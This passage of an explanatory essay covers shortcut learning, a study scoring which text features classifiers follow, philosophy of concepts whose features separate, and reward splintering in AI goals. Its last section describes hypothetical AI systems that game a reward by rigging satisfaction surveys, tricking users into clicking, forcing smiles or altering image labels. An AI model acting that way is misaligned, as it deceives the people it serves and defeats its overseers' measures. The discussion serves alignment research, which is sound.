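The rate is about 0.40 when crossed cases make up 10 per cent of examples and 0.09 when they make up 1 per cent, so learning is more than four times slower when they are rarer. In the simulations, networks eventually learned XOR if crossed cases were common enough, but they kept the spurious feature. Some neurons responded mainly to XOR and others mainly to the spurious feature, so the network had not bundled the two, and a new last layer could give more weight to the XOR neurons.

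XOR is an unusually hard case because neither input alone predicts the output. Parts of a cow, such as horns or a muzzle, each give some evidence that an animal is a cow, so a real network would probably start learning the intended feature sooner.

The training method also affects which feature a network relies on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that, in experiments with coloured digits, a network learned the colour first and the digit became dominant later. Adding random noise to the images increased the network's reliance on colour, while using fewer examples per update reduced it. The paper's theory predicts that updates using all the data at once favour the shortcut and that small random batches favour the intended feature. However, it assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features.

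### Scoring the strength of text features

Earlier experiments on language models had found that a feature's influence after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) depended on how easily a probe could extract the feature beforehand and how often it occurred with the label. In August 2026, researchers gave each feature a single score to predict which of two perfectly correlated features a classifier would follow.

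The experiment used 37 features of text, each with two values, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, whether it contains code, whether it is confident or hedged, and whether it contains a lie. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 were usable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them.

For each pair, the researchers trained classifiers on two diagonal cells of the two-by-two grid and tested them on the other two. For instance, a classifier trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was tested on Spanish prose and English code, and it generally labeled them by language. They also trained on the opposite diagonal, English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests in all. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one version, they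 fine-tuned the whole model to answer "X" or "Y". In another, they left the model unchanged and trained a probe on its activity, averaged over the passage.

To score a contest between features $A$ and $B$, they took the log-odds that the classifier followed $A$ in each of the two crossed cells and averaged them. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in units called nats, so 0 means even odds and 5 means about 148 to 1. They then found the strengths $s$ that best fitted all the contests:

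$$D(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

This works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game.

As an invented example, suppose that when language is tested against code, the log-odds in favour of language are 5 for Spanish prose and 3 for English code, so $D = 4$. Suppose also that code beats hedging by 1. If we set the strength of hedging to 0, code has a strength of 1 and language has a strength of 5. The predicted log-odds for language against hedging are therefore $5 - 0 = 5$, which means the classifier would follow language with a probability of about 99.3 per cent, although nobody has tested this pair.

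The researchers checked such predictions by leaving out one pair at a time and calculating the strengths from the remaining pairs. They also counted how often the winners were consistent, meaning that if $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, then $A$ beat $C$.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the omitted pair predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Consistent groups of three features | 98.4% | 99.7% |

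Differences in passage length predicted which feature the network relied on only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. The rankings were similar in other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning, where 1 means an identical order.

Simple geometry explains most of the probe results. Let $\delta_A$ be the difference that feature $A$ makes to the model's average activity, and $\delta_B$ the difference that $B$ makes. If these differences simply add up, the two training classes lie at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A + \delta_B)$ around a common midpoint, and the probe points roughly along $\delta_A + \delta_B$. A crossed case with $A$ but not $B$ lies at $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A - \delta_B)$, so its score is

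$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_A - \delta_B)\cdot(\delta_A + \delta_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\delta_A\rVert^2 - \lVert\delta_B\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe follows whichever feature changes the activity more. If the first feature changes it by a vector of length 3 and the second by a vector of length 2, the score is 2.5 in favour of the first. This is very close to amplification, but measured inside the model instead of in its input.

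Fine-tuning fits this explanation less well. The two rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.63, down from 0.87 for an earlier set of 21 features. Many of the disagreements involved marks that the researchers had inserted into the text, such as a random string. These marks affected fine-tuning far more than their effect on average activity would suggest. Activity just before the model answers predicted fine-tuning better, with a correlation of 0.85.

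### Why lying is a weak feature

The strongest features included the language of a passage and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits). Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to distinguish lies from true statements is therefore likely to rely on almost any other consistent difference between them.

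In one contest between tone and truth, the training passages were either emotional and false or unemotional and true. The researchers then tested the classifier on an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that an emperor had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to make the tides. The classifier labelled the passage by tone, giving it the same label as the true ones. Making the weaker feature more intense generally had little effect. It moved the result towards that feature by an average of 3.7 nats for fine-tuning and 0.2 for probes, while clear contests were often decided by 5 to 20 nats.

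A small model may be poor at recognising lies. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained considerable strength and could compete with other features, but the other safety-related ones mostly remained weak.

Naming the intended feature in the prompt was more effective. When the prompt asked the model to classify passages by their use of specific figures and ignore everything else, the fine-tuned model usually relied more on that feature. In the larger model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. The probes hardly changed, even though the model read the same instruction before the passage. The instruction seems to affect how the model answers much more than how it represents the text.

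Adding examples from one crossed cell, labelled by the weaker feature, moved nearly every result 10 to 20 nats towards that feature. In 69 per cent of pairs, the classifier then also followed the weaker feature in the remaining cell, which it had never seen. It usually failed to do so when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved features such as lying.

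### Where a single score fails

If each feature had a single strength, the model would learn the same feature whichever way the two were correlated. This was usually true, with clear exceptions. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood, but when they fine-tuned it to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model learned when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with the use of parentheses.

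Such reversals occurred almost only in fine-tuning. This may be because, in a probe, reversing the correlation changes the sign of $\delta_B$ but not its length. The reversals tended to occur when the model represented the two features in similar directions, but some features with similar directions showed no reversal, and the researchers could not find the cause.

Results were also unpredictable when two features had nearly equal strengths. In these cases, about 40 per cent of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer for almost every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on. With six correlated features instead of two, probes and fine-tuning agreed less.

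People designed the study's experiments and wrote the report, but AI systems did most of the work in between, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80 per cent chance of being correct. They are most concerned about the generated text, which they only spot-checked. For example, an unnoticed pattern in how a model writes lies could change how strong lying appears to be.

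### Predicting an assumption from its parts

Suppose developers plan to train a code detector on Spanish code and English prose. From contests involving other features, they could predict that the detector will rely on language. Its ground would then be that a passage is in Spanish, and anyone who used it to find code would be assuming that Spanish passages contain code. The developers could state this assumption before training. In this limited sense, developers can predict a learned concept's hidden assumption from its parts, at least when one feature is much stronger than the other.

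The prediction concerns only the detector's answers. The model may still represent code separately from Spanish, so a large difference in strength is not evidence of a bundle. A small difference is also hard to interpret, because a classifier that requires both features, one that accepts either and one that always gives the same answer could all have an average score close to zero. Feature strengths did not predict how the results in the two crossed cells would differ.

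A feature's strength also depends on the model, the training method and sometimes the direction of the correlation, so developers would need scores from conditions similar to their own. The scores don't measure how often the assumption fails, and they cover only features that somebody has already listed.

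## When co-occurring features make a sound concept, and what happens when they separate

Someone who sees a fox's coat and muzzle and infers that the animal has lungs is relying, with good reason, on a link between features. Almost every useful concept links features this way, since a concept that implied nothing beyond the features used to apply it would give its user no new information. Whether the concept is sound depends on why its features occur together and whether they will continue to.

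### Mechanisms, laws and stable correlations

The philosopher Richard Boyd's influential account of sound bundles uses biological species as a central example. Members of a species share many properties, but no single property is necessary, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. The properties occur together because interbreeding, common descent and natural selection keep producing them together. Boyd called such a group of properties a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. On this account, we can infer lungs from a muzzle because the same processes produce both. Cows and grass have a weaker connection. Farmers keep cows on pasture because cows eat grass, but this doesn't put grass around a cow on a beach.

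A concept that rests on many assumptions can survive losing one. In a 1962 paper, Hilary Putnam described law-cluster concepts, which people identify through many laws at once. "Energy" is such a concept. When Einstein's theory changed the formula for kinetic energy, physicists went on talking about energy because most of the other laws involving it still held. Putnam contrasted this with "bachelor", which has a single criterion. If people stopped requiring bachelors to be unmarried, they would change the word's meaning.

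*Kind concepts as idealised models*, from the University of Leeds, argues that scientific concepts simplify the world as scientific models do, and compares a kind to a line on a graph that goes beyond the dots it connects. If so, a sound concept will have some exceptions, and a single case in which its usual features separate does not refute it.

Machine-learning researchers often don't know which mechanism produced a correlation, so some of them test whether it is stable. Bell and Wang quote a paper by Arjovsky and colleagues that calls a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. One way to check is to keep data from different environments separate. For a feature $a$, a label $y$ and environments $e$ and $e'$, the link is stable if

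$$P(y \mid a, e) = P(y \mid a, e')$$

Suppose that 95 per cent of photographs of grass taken on dairy farms contain a cow, but only 1 per cent of those taken in city parks do. A muzzle of the right shape might indicate a cow 99 per cent of the time in both places. Only the link from muzzle to cow is stable across these two environments. But Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every possible environment, and that researchers rarely say which environments they have in mind.

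Two features can have a stable link even if neither causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of the size of the tides and the brightness of the nights. Tides don't light the sky, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but the phase of the Moon affects both, so either could help predict the other for centuries. In Boyd's terms, the Moon is the mechanism that holds the two features together.

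### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical test for whether a single hidden quantity accounts for what several observations have in common. A latent is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations and $\Lambda$ a latent. The latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

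$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means the observations are independent given the latent, so once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ doesn't help us predict $X_2$. Redundancy means we can work out the latent from either observation alone. For example, in a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, measuring any reasonably large region gives nearly the same temperature. Once we know that temperature, knowing how particles move in one region barely helps us predict how they move in a distant one. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent for the regions of the gas.

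The tides show how the conditions can exclude an obvious candidate. In a simplified version, the Moon has three phases:

| Moon | Tides | Nights |
|---|---|---|
| Full | large | bright |
| New | large | dark |
| Quarter | small | in between |

The Moon's phase satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because a large tide could mean a full moon or a new one. A coarser latent, whether the Sun, Earth and Moon are in line, satisfies both conditions. We can work it out from the tide, or from whether the night is either very bright or very dark. Once we know that the three bodies are in line, knowing the tide doesn't help us predict whether the night is bright. This latent contains exactly the information that the two observations share.

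Wentworth and Lorell use a strong version of redundancy, which requires each observation alone to determine the latent. An explanatory essay, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, also describes a weak version, which requires only that we can still recover the latent when any one observation is missing. The two versions are equivalent for two observations but can differ greatly for many. If somebody flips a biased coin 1,000 times, leaving out one flip hardly changes our estimate of the bias, but a single flip tells us very little. Treating the first 500 flips as one observation and the last 500 as another approximately satisfies the strong version.

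Natural latents matter for concepts because they carry over between different ways of describing the world. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. If the first observer's latent is natural, it must be a function of the second's. This is because each observation alone determines the natural latent, so it is information the observations share, and the second observer's latent must contain everything they share.

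Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. The second observer could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as a latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent that is a function of every possible choice must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is what redundancy requires. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately, and suggest that scientists could use them to check whether a concept is likely to survive in future theories.

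### A species, and a cow with grass

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* tests the concept of a species by taking large random groups of dogs as the observations. A single dog might have only three legs, but any group of 1,000 will show that dogs usually have four. Each group shows roughly the same general properties of dogs. Given those properties, the groups are nearly independent, apart from links between close relatives, so the properties are approximately a natural latent.

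This test compares dogs with each other, while a bundle joins features of one animal, so we can adapt the test by treating features as the observations. Suppose a bird-watcher knows mute swans, which are white with orange bills, and black swans, which have red bills. Once the watcher knows that a bird is a swan, its plumage still predicts the colour of its bill, so "swan" doesn't satisfy mediation. The finer concept of species accounts for the link. When mediation fails like this, a concept may cover several kinds that are worth separating.

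In training data with only cows on grass and camels on sand, "cow with grass" is an exact natural latent. Let $X_1$ indicate whether a photograph contains a cow and $X_2$ whether it contains grass. Either variable determines whether the photograph shows a cow with grass. Given that answer, both variables are fixed, so they are trivially independent.

Even one kind of crossed case prevents an exact match. Suppose some photographs show cows on grass and others show grass without a cow. Then $f_1$ must give the same value for "cow" and "no cow", because both must match the value $f_2$ gives for "grass". The latent is therefore constant, and a constant latent satisfies mediation only if cows and grass are independent. The discussion under *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the general point that nontrivial exact natural latents require some combinations to have zero probability.

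An approximate match is still possible. Suppose half the photographs contain a cow, and a share $c$ are crossed cases, split equally between cows without grass and grass without cows. If we take the presence of a cow as the latent, mediation holds exactly. The error in redundancy is the uncertainty about the cow that remains once we know about the grass, which in bits is

$$H(c) = -c\log_2 c - (1-c)\log_2(1-c)$$

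| Crossed cases | Remaining uncertainty about the cow |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |

At 50 per cent, grass doesn't help predict whether a cow is present. At 1 per cent, the bundle of cow and grass still nearly meets both conditions, though it will fail for a cow on a beach. The test therefore shows only whether a bundle fits the population tested. To distinguish a sound bundle, such as a species, from a cow with grass, we also need to know what makes the features occur together or compare several environments.

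*Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes a physical system whose latents depend on its conditions. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, tiny magnets on a grid tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent and share nothing to infer. When it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and one can infer the overall direction from any large region. Someone who had studied only strongly linked magnets might assume that every such grid has an overall direction.

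One reader of the essay points out that no single atom of a dog shows that it belongs to a dog, so the strong version of redundancy is too strict for atoms. The reply is that this is true, and that the weak version is too lax, because one could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. Work on a better condition is continuing, according to the same reply. Another reader, commenting on *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, objects that nobody can collect groups of dogs without already having the concept of a dog. The reply is that clustering algorithms solve similar problems by adjusting the groups and their typical properties until they fit each other. This doesn't settle which features to compare, and someone who never thought to record the grass could not discover that it was part of the concept.

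### Relevance and harm

When researchers call a correlation spurious, they are also judging what is relevant. That judgment depends on the task, as with the waterbirds and their habitats, and on the dataset's labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", in which a person holds up a fish. Computer-vision researchers would usually regard the person as irrelevant, partly because ImageNet has a label for "tench" but none for "angler".

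A correlation can also be stable and relevant but still harmful to use. Much online abuse targets minorities, so posts that mention those minorities are more likely to be abusive. A filter that relies on this correlation also removes harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. Suppose it removes 10,000 posts, of which 9,500 are abusive and the other 500 all come from one small group. Only 5 per cent of the removals are mistakes, but that figure doesn't show that one group bears all of them.

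A correlation can be a problem even when it is accurate. Most chief executives of the largest American companies are men, so an image generator that draws only men when asked for a chief executive is following a real pattern. Whether it should follow that pattern depends on whether people want its pictures to reflect the present world or a more equal one, and Bell and Wang argue that this cannot be settled with statistics. They conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on how the data relate to researchers' expectations.

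This conclusion is right about the word "spurious". People have to choose the task and the population, and decide which harms matter. Once they have done so, however, much can be measured, such as how often grass appears without a cow.

### Phlogiston, mass and temperature

The history of science offers several examples of people finding that features they had joined could separate.

Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that materials lost this substance when they burned. The theory explained why a candle goes out in a sealed jar, since the air could absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston. But metals gain weight when heated in air, which is hard to explain if they are losing something. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning substances combine with a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. Some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, but most eventually gave up the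 concept.

The concept of phlogiston still captured a real link between two observations. Air in which a candle has gone out is also bad for breathing, and chemists had connected these facts by calling such air "full of phlogiston". Lack of oxygen now explains much of that link. Philosophers disagree about whether chemists who spoke of phlogiston were therefore referring to something real. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, notes that tying a word's reference to whatever was present when people first used it risks making "phlogiston" a name for air without oxygen. He thinks the word referred to nothing. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, describes the wider dilemma that theories tying reference to causes make it too easy for a word to refer, while theories tying it to descriptions can't explain how a word keeps its reference when scientists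 change their descriptions.

Mass had a different fate. In Newtonian physics, an object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. Relativity separates these two assumptions. An object has a proper mass $m_0$, which is the same for every observer, and a relativistic mass $m$, which gives its momentum when multiplied by its velocity:

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

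Here $v$ is the object's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. Neither quantity satisfies both Newtonian assumptions. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that nothing determines which quantity Newtonians meant by "mass". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the word partially referred to both.

On Field's view, a Newtonian statement about mass can be true because it is true of both relativistic mass and proper mass. For example, a parked lorry has more of both than a parked bicycle. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true of relativistic mass but false of proper mass, so it is neither true nor false. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that some central statements of an old theory cannot be translated into the language of its successor. Field's account is less drastic, because relativity has words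 for both of the quantities that Newtonians did not distinguish.

Newtonians had no practical way to notice the difference between relativistic mass and proper mass, because at speeds far below that of light, relativistic mass is larger by a fraction of about $v^2/2c^2$.

| Speed | Relativistic mass divided by proper mass |
|---|---|
| 300 m/s, near the speed of sound | 1 + 5 parts in 10<sup>13</sup> |
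| 30 km/s, the Earth in its orbit | 1 + 5 parts in 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 10% of the speed of light | 1.005 |
| 80% of the speed of light | 1.67 |

Early physicists effectively never saw the two quantities separate. The quantities occurred together as consistently as cows and grass did in the training photographs, although a law of nature ensured this at low speeds.

Scientists kept the concept of temperature while adding new ways to measure it, as Brandom's defence of the concept describes. They also had to reject some grounds for judging temperature. Liquids usually expand when they get hotter, but water contracts between 0 and 4 °C, so a water thermometer would fall as the weather warmed within that range. Because mercury, gases and other thermometers still agreed about the direction of change, scientists could attribute the fault to water. When a concept rests on many features and one separates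 from the rest, the others can help to decide which to trust. If it rests on only two, a case that has one without the other shows only that they can separate.

People have also had to stop drawing some conclusions from temperature. In *Philosophy as the Study of Defective Concepts*, Scharp considers the claim that a month averaging 10 °C is twice as hot as one averaging 5 °C. In Fahrenheit, the averages are 50 and 41, so the ratio is no longer two to one. On the absolute scale, which starts at the lowest possible temperature, the warmer month is less than 2 per cent hotter. The concept still sometimes has to be split. In a fluorescent lamp, the electrons can have a temperature above 10,000 °C while the rest of the gas is only warm, so physicists give the electrons a separate temperature.

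When features separate, then, people have at least four ways to respond, and they can use more than one for the same concept.

| Response | Example | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | phlogiston | explained burning by another substance |
| Split | mass | distinguished proper from relativistic mass |
| Widen | temperature | accepted new measures and corrected old ones |
| Keep as an approximation | Newtonian mass | went on using it at low speeds |

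### Why a loose definition is usually harmless

Papineau argues that scientists usually know what they are referring to, even though they rarely say exactly which assumptions define a word. He divides the assumptions about a term into those that certainly belong to its definition, $T_y$ ("yes"), those that perhaps do, $T_p$, and those that certainly don't, $T_n$. The loosest possible definition uses only $T_y$, and the strictest uses both $T_y$ and $T_p$.

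If only one thing satisfies the loosest definition of a concept, and it also satisfies the strictest, then every definition in between describes that same thing. For example, chemists might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, with a different kind for each element, combining in simple ratios. Whether the definition also includes "atoms have a nucleus" makes no difference in practice, because everything that meets the basic description has a nucleus.

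The same reasoning applies to swans. A European in 1600 might not have known whether whiteness was part of what "swan" meant or only a fact about swans. As long as all the birds with the right shape were white, a definition that included whiteness picked out the same birds as one that didn't. The two definitions differ only for birds that have the right shape but aren't white, so the ambiguity starts to matter when somebody sees a black swan.

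Papineau describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes nothing satisfies the strictest definition. People took a straight line to be the shortest path between two points, and also assumed that straight lines obey Euclid's geometry. Physicists then found that the shortest paths in physical space don't obey it. One could say either that there are no physical straight lines or that physical straight lines aren't Euclidean. In other cases, several things satisfy the loosest definition. Various stretches of DNA meet the basic criteria for "gene", and both kinds of mass meet the Newtonian criteria for "mass".

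Scientists then need to tighten the definition, but Papineau doubts that anything makes one choice right. He suspects that the choice often depends on how scientists want to present themselves. They keep the old word if they want to continue a tradition, or say that the old thing doesn't exist if they want to break with it. He doesn't think this threatens scientific truth, because only the choice of words is open, and scientists still need evidence to establish what the world is like.

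### Whether built-in assumptions predict collapse

The history of phlogiston seems to support the idea that concepts with built-in assumptions are abandoned when people learn more detail, while descriptive ones survive. Chemists dropped the word "phlogiston", which referred to a substance thought to leave wood as it burns, but they still call wood "combustible", which only describes what wood does near a flame. Papineau's list of abandoned terms also includes "witch", which implied magic powers.

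But other examples count against the claim. Energy, mass and temperature all appear in many laws and so carry many assumptions, and all three are still in use. Papineau compares caloric with electricity. Scientists once thought both were fluids, and that caloric carried heat. They later rejected both fluids, but kept the word "electricity" and dropped "caloric". If the two concepts carried similar assumptions, the number of assumptions can't explain why only one survived.

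Electricity and caloric may be less alike than Papineau suggests. Electric charge is conserved, as a fluid would be, whereas rubbing two objects together can produce heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing. Something real therefore still fits much of the old description of electricity, while less fits the description of caloric. This suggests that how much of a concept's role something real still fills, once the false assumptions are removed, predicts what happens to the concept better than the number of assumptions does.

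A calculation shows why the number alone is a poor guide. Suppose a concept has 20 assumptions, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. If the concept fails whenever any of them is false, its chance of surviving is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Suppose each assumption in a concept has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If a concept survives only when all its assumptions are true, one with 20 assumptions is much more fragile than one with a single assumption. But if people keep the larger concept whenever at least 15 of its 20 assumptions are true, it has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of surviving and is safer than the simple one. Putnam's law-cluster concepts behave this way. David Lewis suggested a similar rule, that a term refers to whatever satisfies most of the assumptions about it. Papineau objects that some assumptions matter more than others and that nobody knows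 how to count them. Real assumptions also tend to fail together, so the 99.9 per cent figure is too high.

Hindsight makes the claim about loaded concepts hard to test. Today we say that "caloric" meant a fluid, but that early physicists had a false belief about electricity. While both theories were current, it might have been unclear which assumptions were part of each word's meaning. If we wait until a concept has collapsed to decide which assumptions were built into it, the claim will seem true whatever happens. Philosophers also chose these famous examples for their arguments, so the examples don't show how often concepts collapse.

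It is most defensible to say only that a concept is at risk when its use depends on one particular assumption and nothing else in the world could support that use if the assumption were false. Descriptive concepts are safer mainly because using them commits us to less. "Combustible" survived the chemical revolution, but no one could have used it to explain why a candle goes out in a sealed jar.

### Replacing a concept for some jobs only

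Scharp thinks people should look for defects in their concepts instead of waiting for a discovery to expose them. In his view, a concept has constitutive principles, which guide how people interpret each other when they use it, and these principles can contradict each other or established facts. He believes most concepts philosophers study, including knowledge and freedom, are inconsistent in some way like this.

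Scharp's main example is truth. People normally infer "'snow is white' is true" from "snow is white", and vice versa. These two steps work like the introduction and elimination rules for "Boche". Applied to the sentence "This sentence is not true", they lead to a contradiction. Scharp proposes replacing truth with two concepts, which separates the grounds of the old concept from its consequences. Ascending truth keeps only the inference from a sentence to its truth, and descending truth keeps only the inference from its truth back to the sentence. Neither concept allows both steps, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

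Scharp would replace the concept of truth only for tasks in which its defect causes problems, such as building a theory of meaning for a language that contains sentences like the one above. People can keep saying "true" elsewhere, since the old concept causes no trouble in most situations. As he writes, "replacement does not entail elimination". He treats mass the same way. Engineers should keep using Newtonian mass to design bridges, because relativity would make the calculations much harder without changing the bridge. But nobody should use Newtonian mass to calibrate the atomic clocks on navigation satellites.

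Papineau and Scharp therefore largely agree on how to treat the concept of mass, since both would leave a concept alone where its fault makes no difference. They disagree more about what counts as a fault. Papineau doesn't count a loose definition as a fault if every way of tightening it picks out the same thing. Scharp calls a concept defective if its principles conflict with the facts, even while people use it successfully.

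The history of mass supports Papineau's patient approach, at least when people discover the difference before it causes harm. An engineer in 1800 had nothing to gain from distinguishing the two masses and no evidence that they differed. But Papineau's condition for harmlessness covers everything the word might apply to, and people can check it only for the cases they have met. Scharp's active approach makes more sense when the first case where the features separate could cause harm. Before doctors use a collapsed-lung detector on an untreated patient, they need to know that it relies on chest drains.

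Scientists usually keep using old concepts alongside new ones when they learn more detail. Of the main examples here, they abandoned only phlogiston and caloric, and even phlogiston linked observations that chemists still link in other ways. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem helps explain why. If an old concept was a natural latent for some observations, a new theory that predicts the same observations and accounts for what they share must contain the information in the old concept, even if scientists drop the word.

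To use an old concept beside a new one, people also need to know where the old one stops working. Physicists know this for mass because they can use the relativistic formula to calculate the error at any speed. Someone with only the old concept cannot calculate it, because the calculation uses a distinction the old concept lacks.

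## Bundled features in learned goals

When an agent uses a concept as a goal, its actions can separate features that used to occur together. Using a concept to describe something usually leaves that thing unchanged. For example, Newtonian mass is a safe approximation for designing a bridge because using it does not make the bridge travel at close to the speed of light, where the approximation fails.

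Suppose a customer-service program has 1,000 ways to get a customer to click "satisfied". Of these, 990 satisfy the customer, and the other 10 trick the customer into clicking. If the program picks a method at random, the assumption that anyone who clicks is satisfied fails 1 per cent of the time. But if the tricks produce clicks most reliably, a program that maximises clicks will always use one, and the assumption will fail every time. The failure rate defined earlier treated the population of inputs as fixed, but here the population depends on what the program does.

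Performativity is a system's influence on its own data. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions change its users' behaviour. They argue that the effect grows with a system's ability to change its surroundings. They leave performativity out of their main argument because the research is still preliminary.

A representation is goal-relevant if a model's choice of what to pursue or avoid depends on it. Bundling two features in such a representation is riskier than bundling them in a label for photographs, because pursuing one feature can lead the model to exactly the cases where the other is missing.

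### Happiness as a bundle

In his essay *Reward splintering for AI design*, Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that most descriptive labels stand for collections of correlated features. He uses the term "splintering" for cases where these features stop occurring together. For example, happy people feel that life is good, smile, say in surveys that they are happy, and have certain chemicals in their brains. They are also living beings with a continuous identity, but people don't mention this because it has always been true.

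These features don't always occur together. Someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" forever. Someone with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, may feel content but lack some of the usual continuity. Armstrong would call the person with amnesia happy and use another word for the program, but he regards both as judgement calls.

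In his terms, model splintering happens when features stop being correlated and a label no longer fits well. Reward splintering happens when someone has used such a label to define a reward, the quantity that an AI tries to increase.

The difference matters because changing the definition of a word in an AI's goal can change how the AI treats people. Psychologists who decide that people with amnesia lack "true happiness" may only be improving a classification. But if an AI that maximises happiness adopts the same definition, its goal no longer includes these people's contentment, and it can sacrifice that contentment for something else.

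### Clicks and smiles

Armstrong's main example is an AI that deals with people one at a time. After each interaction, the person clicks to say whether they are happy or disappointed with it, and the AI receives a reward of 1 for happy or 0 for disappointed. The AI also keeps its own list of features, which grows in steps.

1. At first, the list contains only the click, the AI's own behaviour and the reward. The click and the reward always match.
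2. The AI adds a feature for whether the person started in a good mood. This helps it to predict clicks but gives it no reason to doubt that the reward depends on them.
3. The AI adds a feature for whether the person smiled, and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly. The reward could depend on the click, the smile or a mixture. The rewarded feature has splintered, but the reward has not, because whatever increases one also increases the other in the data so far.
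4. The AI meets people who smile but leave before the survey, and bored people who click at random. The possible rewards now disagree, so the reward itself has splintered.

In the last step, people produce the crossed cases, but an AI can also produce them. Armstrong gives an example in the podcast interview AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI is rewarded for images of smiling people. These images have the word "happy" written on them, while images of other people have the word "sad". Expression and text always match until the AI learns to change the text and can put "happy" on an unsmiling face. Similarly, an AI that enforces the law might be trained while the laws are fixed and later become powerful enough to influence them. The essay suggests that an AI should be especially cautious when its own choices break a correlation.

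Goals can also conflict even if they were never correlated in training. Suppose an AI is rewarded for making people happy when it works as a social worker, and for enforcing the law when it works as a police officer. If no training case involved both goals, the training data don't determine what it should do when enforcing the law makes somebody unhappy. More knowledge can sometimes help. The AI might notice that its programmers approve of both happiness and law enforcement, and treat approval as the more general goal.

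### How far the possible goals diverge

Armstrong proposes a number that shows when reward splintering has become serious. He starts with every candidate reward $r$ that roughly fits the training data and gives it a weight:

$$f(r) = e^{-d(r,R)-c(r)}$$

Here $d(r,R)$ is the distance between the candidate and the reward $R$ that the AI received in training, and $c(r)$ is the candidate's complexity. Simple candidates that fit well get the most weight. Let $m(r)$ be the most of reward $r$ that the AI could expect to get if it pursued nothing else. The measure of splintering is

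$$S = \sum_r f(r)\,m(r) \;-\; m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

The first term is the weighted sum of what each candidate could reach alone. The second is the most that a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) could achieve for the weighted mixture of all the candidates.

As an invented example, give clicks and smiles a weight of 0.5 each, and suppose the AI has three policies.

| Policy | Clicks | Smiles | Mixture |
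|---|---|---|---|
| Give good service | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Rig the survey | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Force people to smile | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Each candidate alone could reach 1.0, so the first term is $0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 1.0$. The best policy for the mixture is good service, which reaches 0.8, so the measure is $1.0 - 0.8 = 0.2$. If good service were the only policy available, both terms would be 0.8 and the measure would be 0.

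The measure can be zero, as this case shows, although the essay calls it "always positive". It can never be negative, because the best policy for the mixture can't produce more of any candidate reward than that candidate's own best policy would.

In this example, the bundle of clicks and smiles is harmless until the AI gains the other two options, because an AI that pursues only clicks gives good service when it can do nothing else. Once it can rig the survey, clicks rise from 0.8 to 1.0 and smiles fall from 0.8 to 0.1, although its goal has not changed. Tests run before then would have shown no problem.

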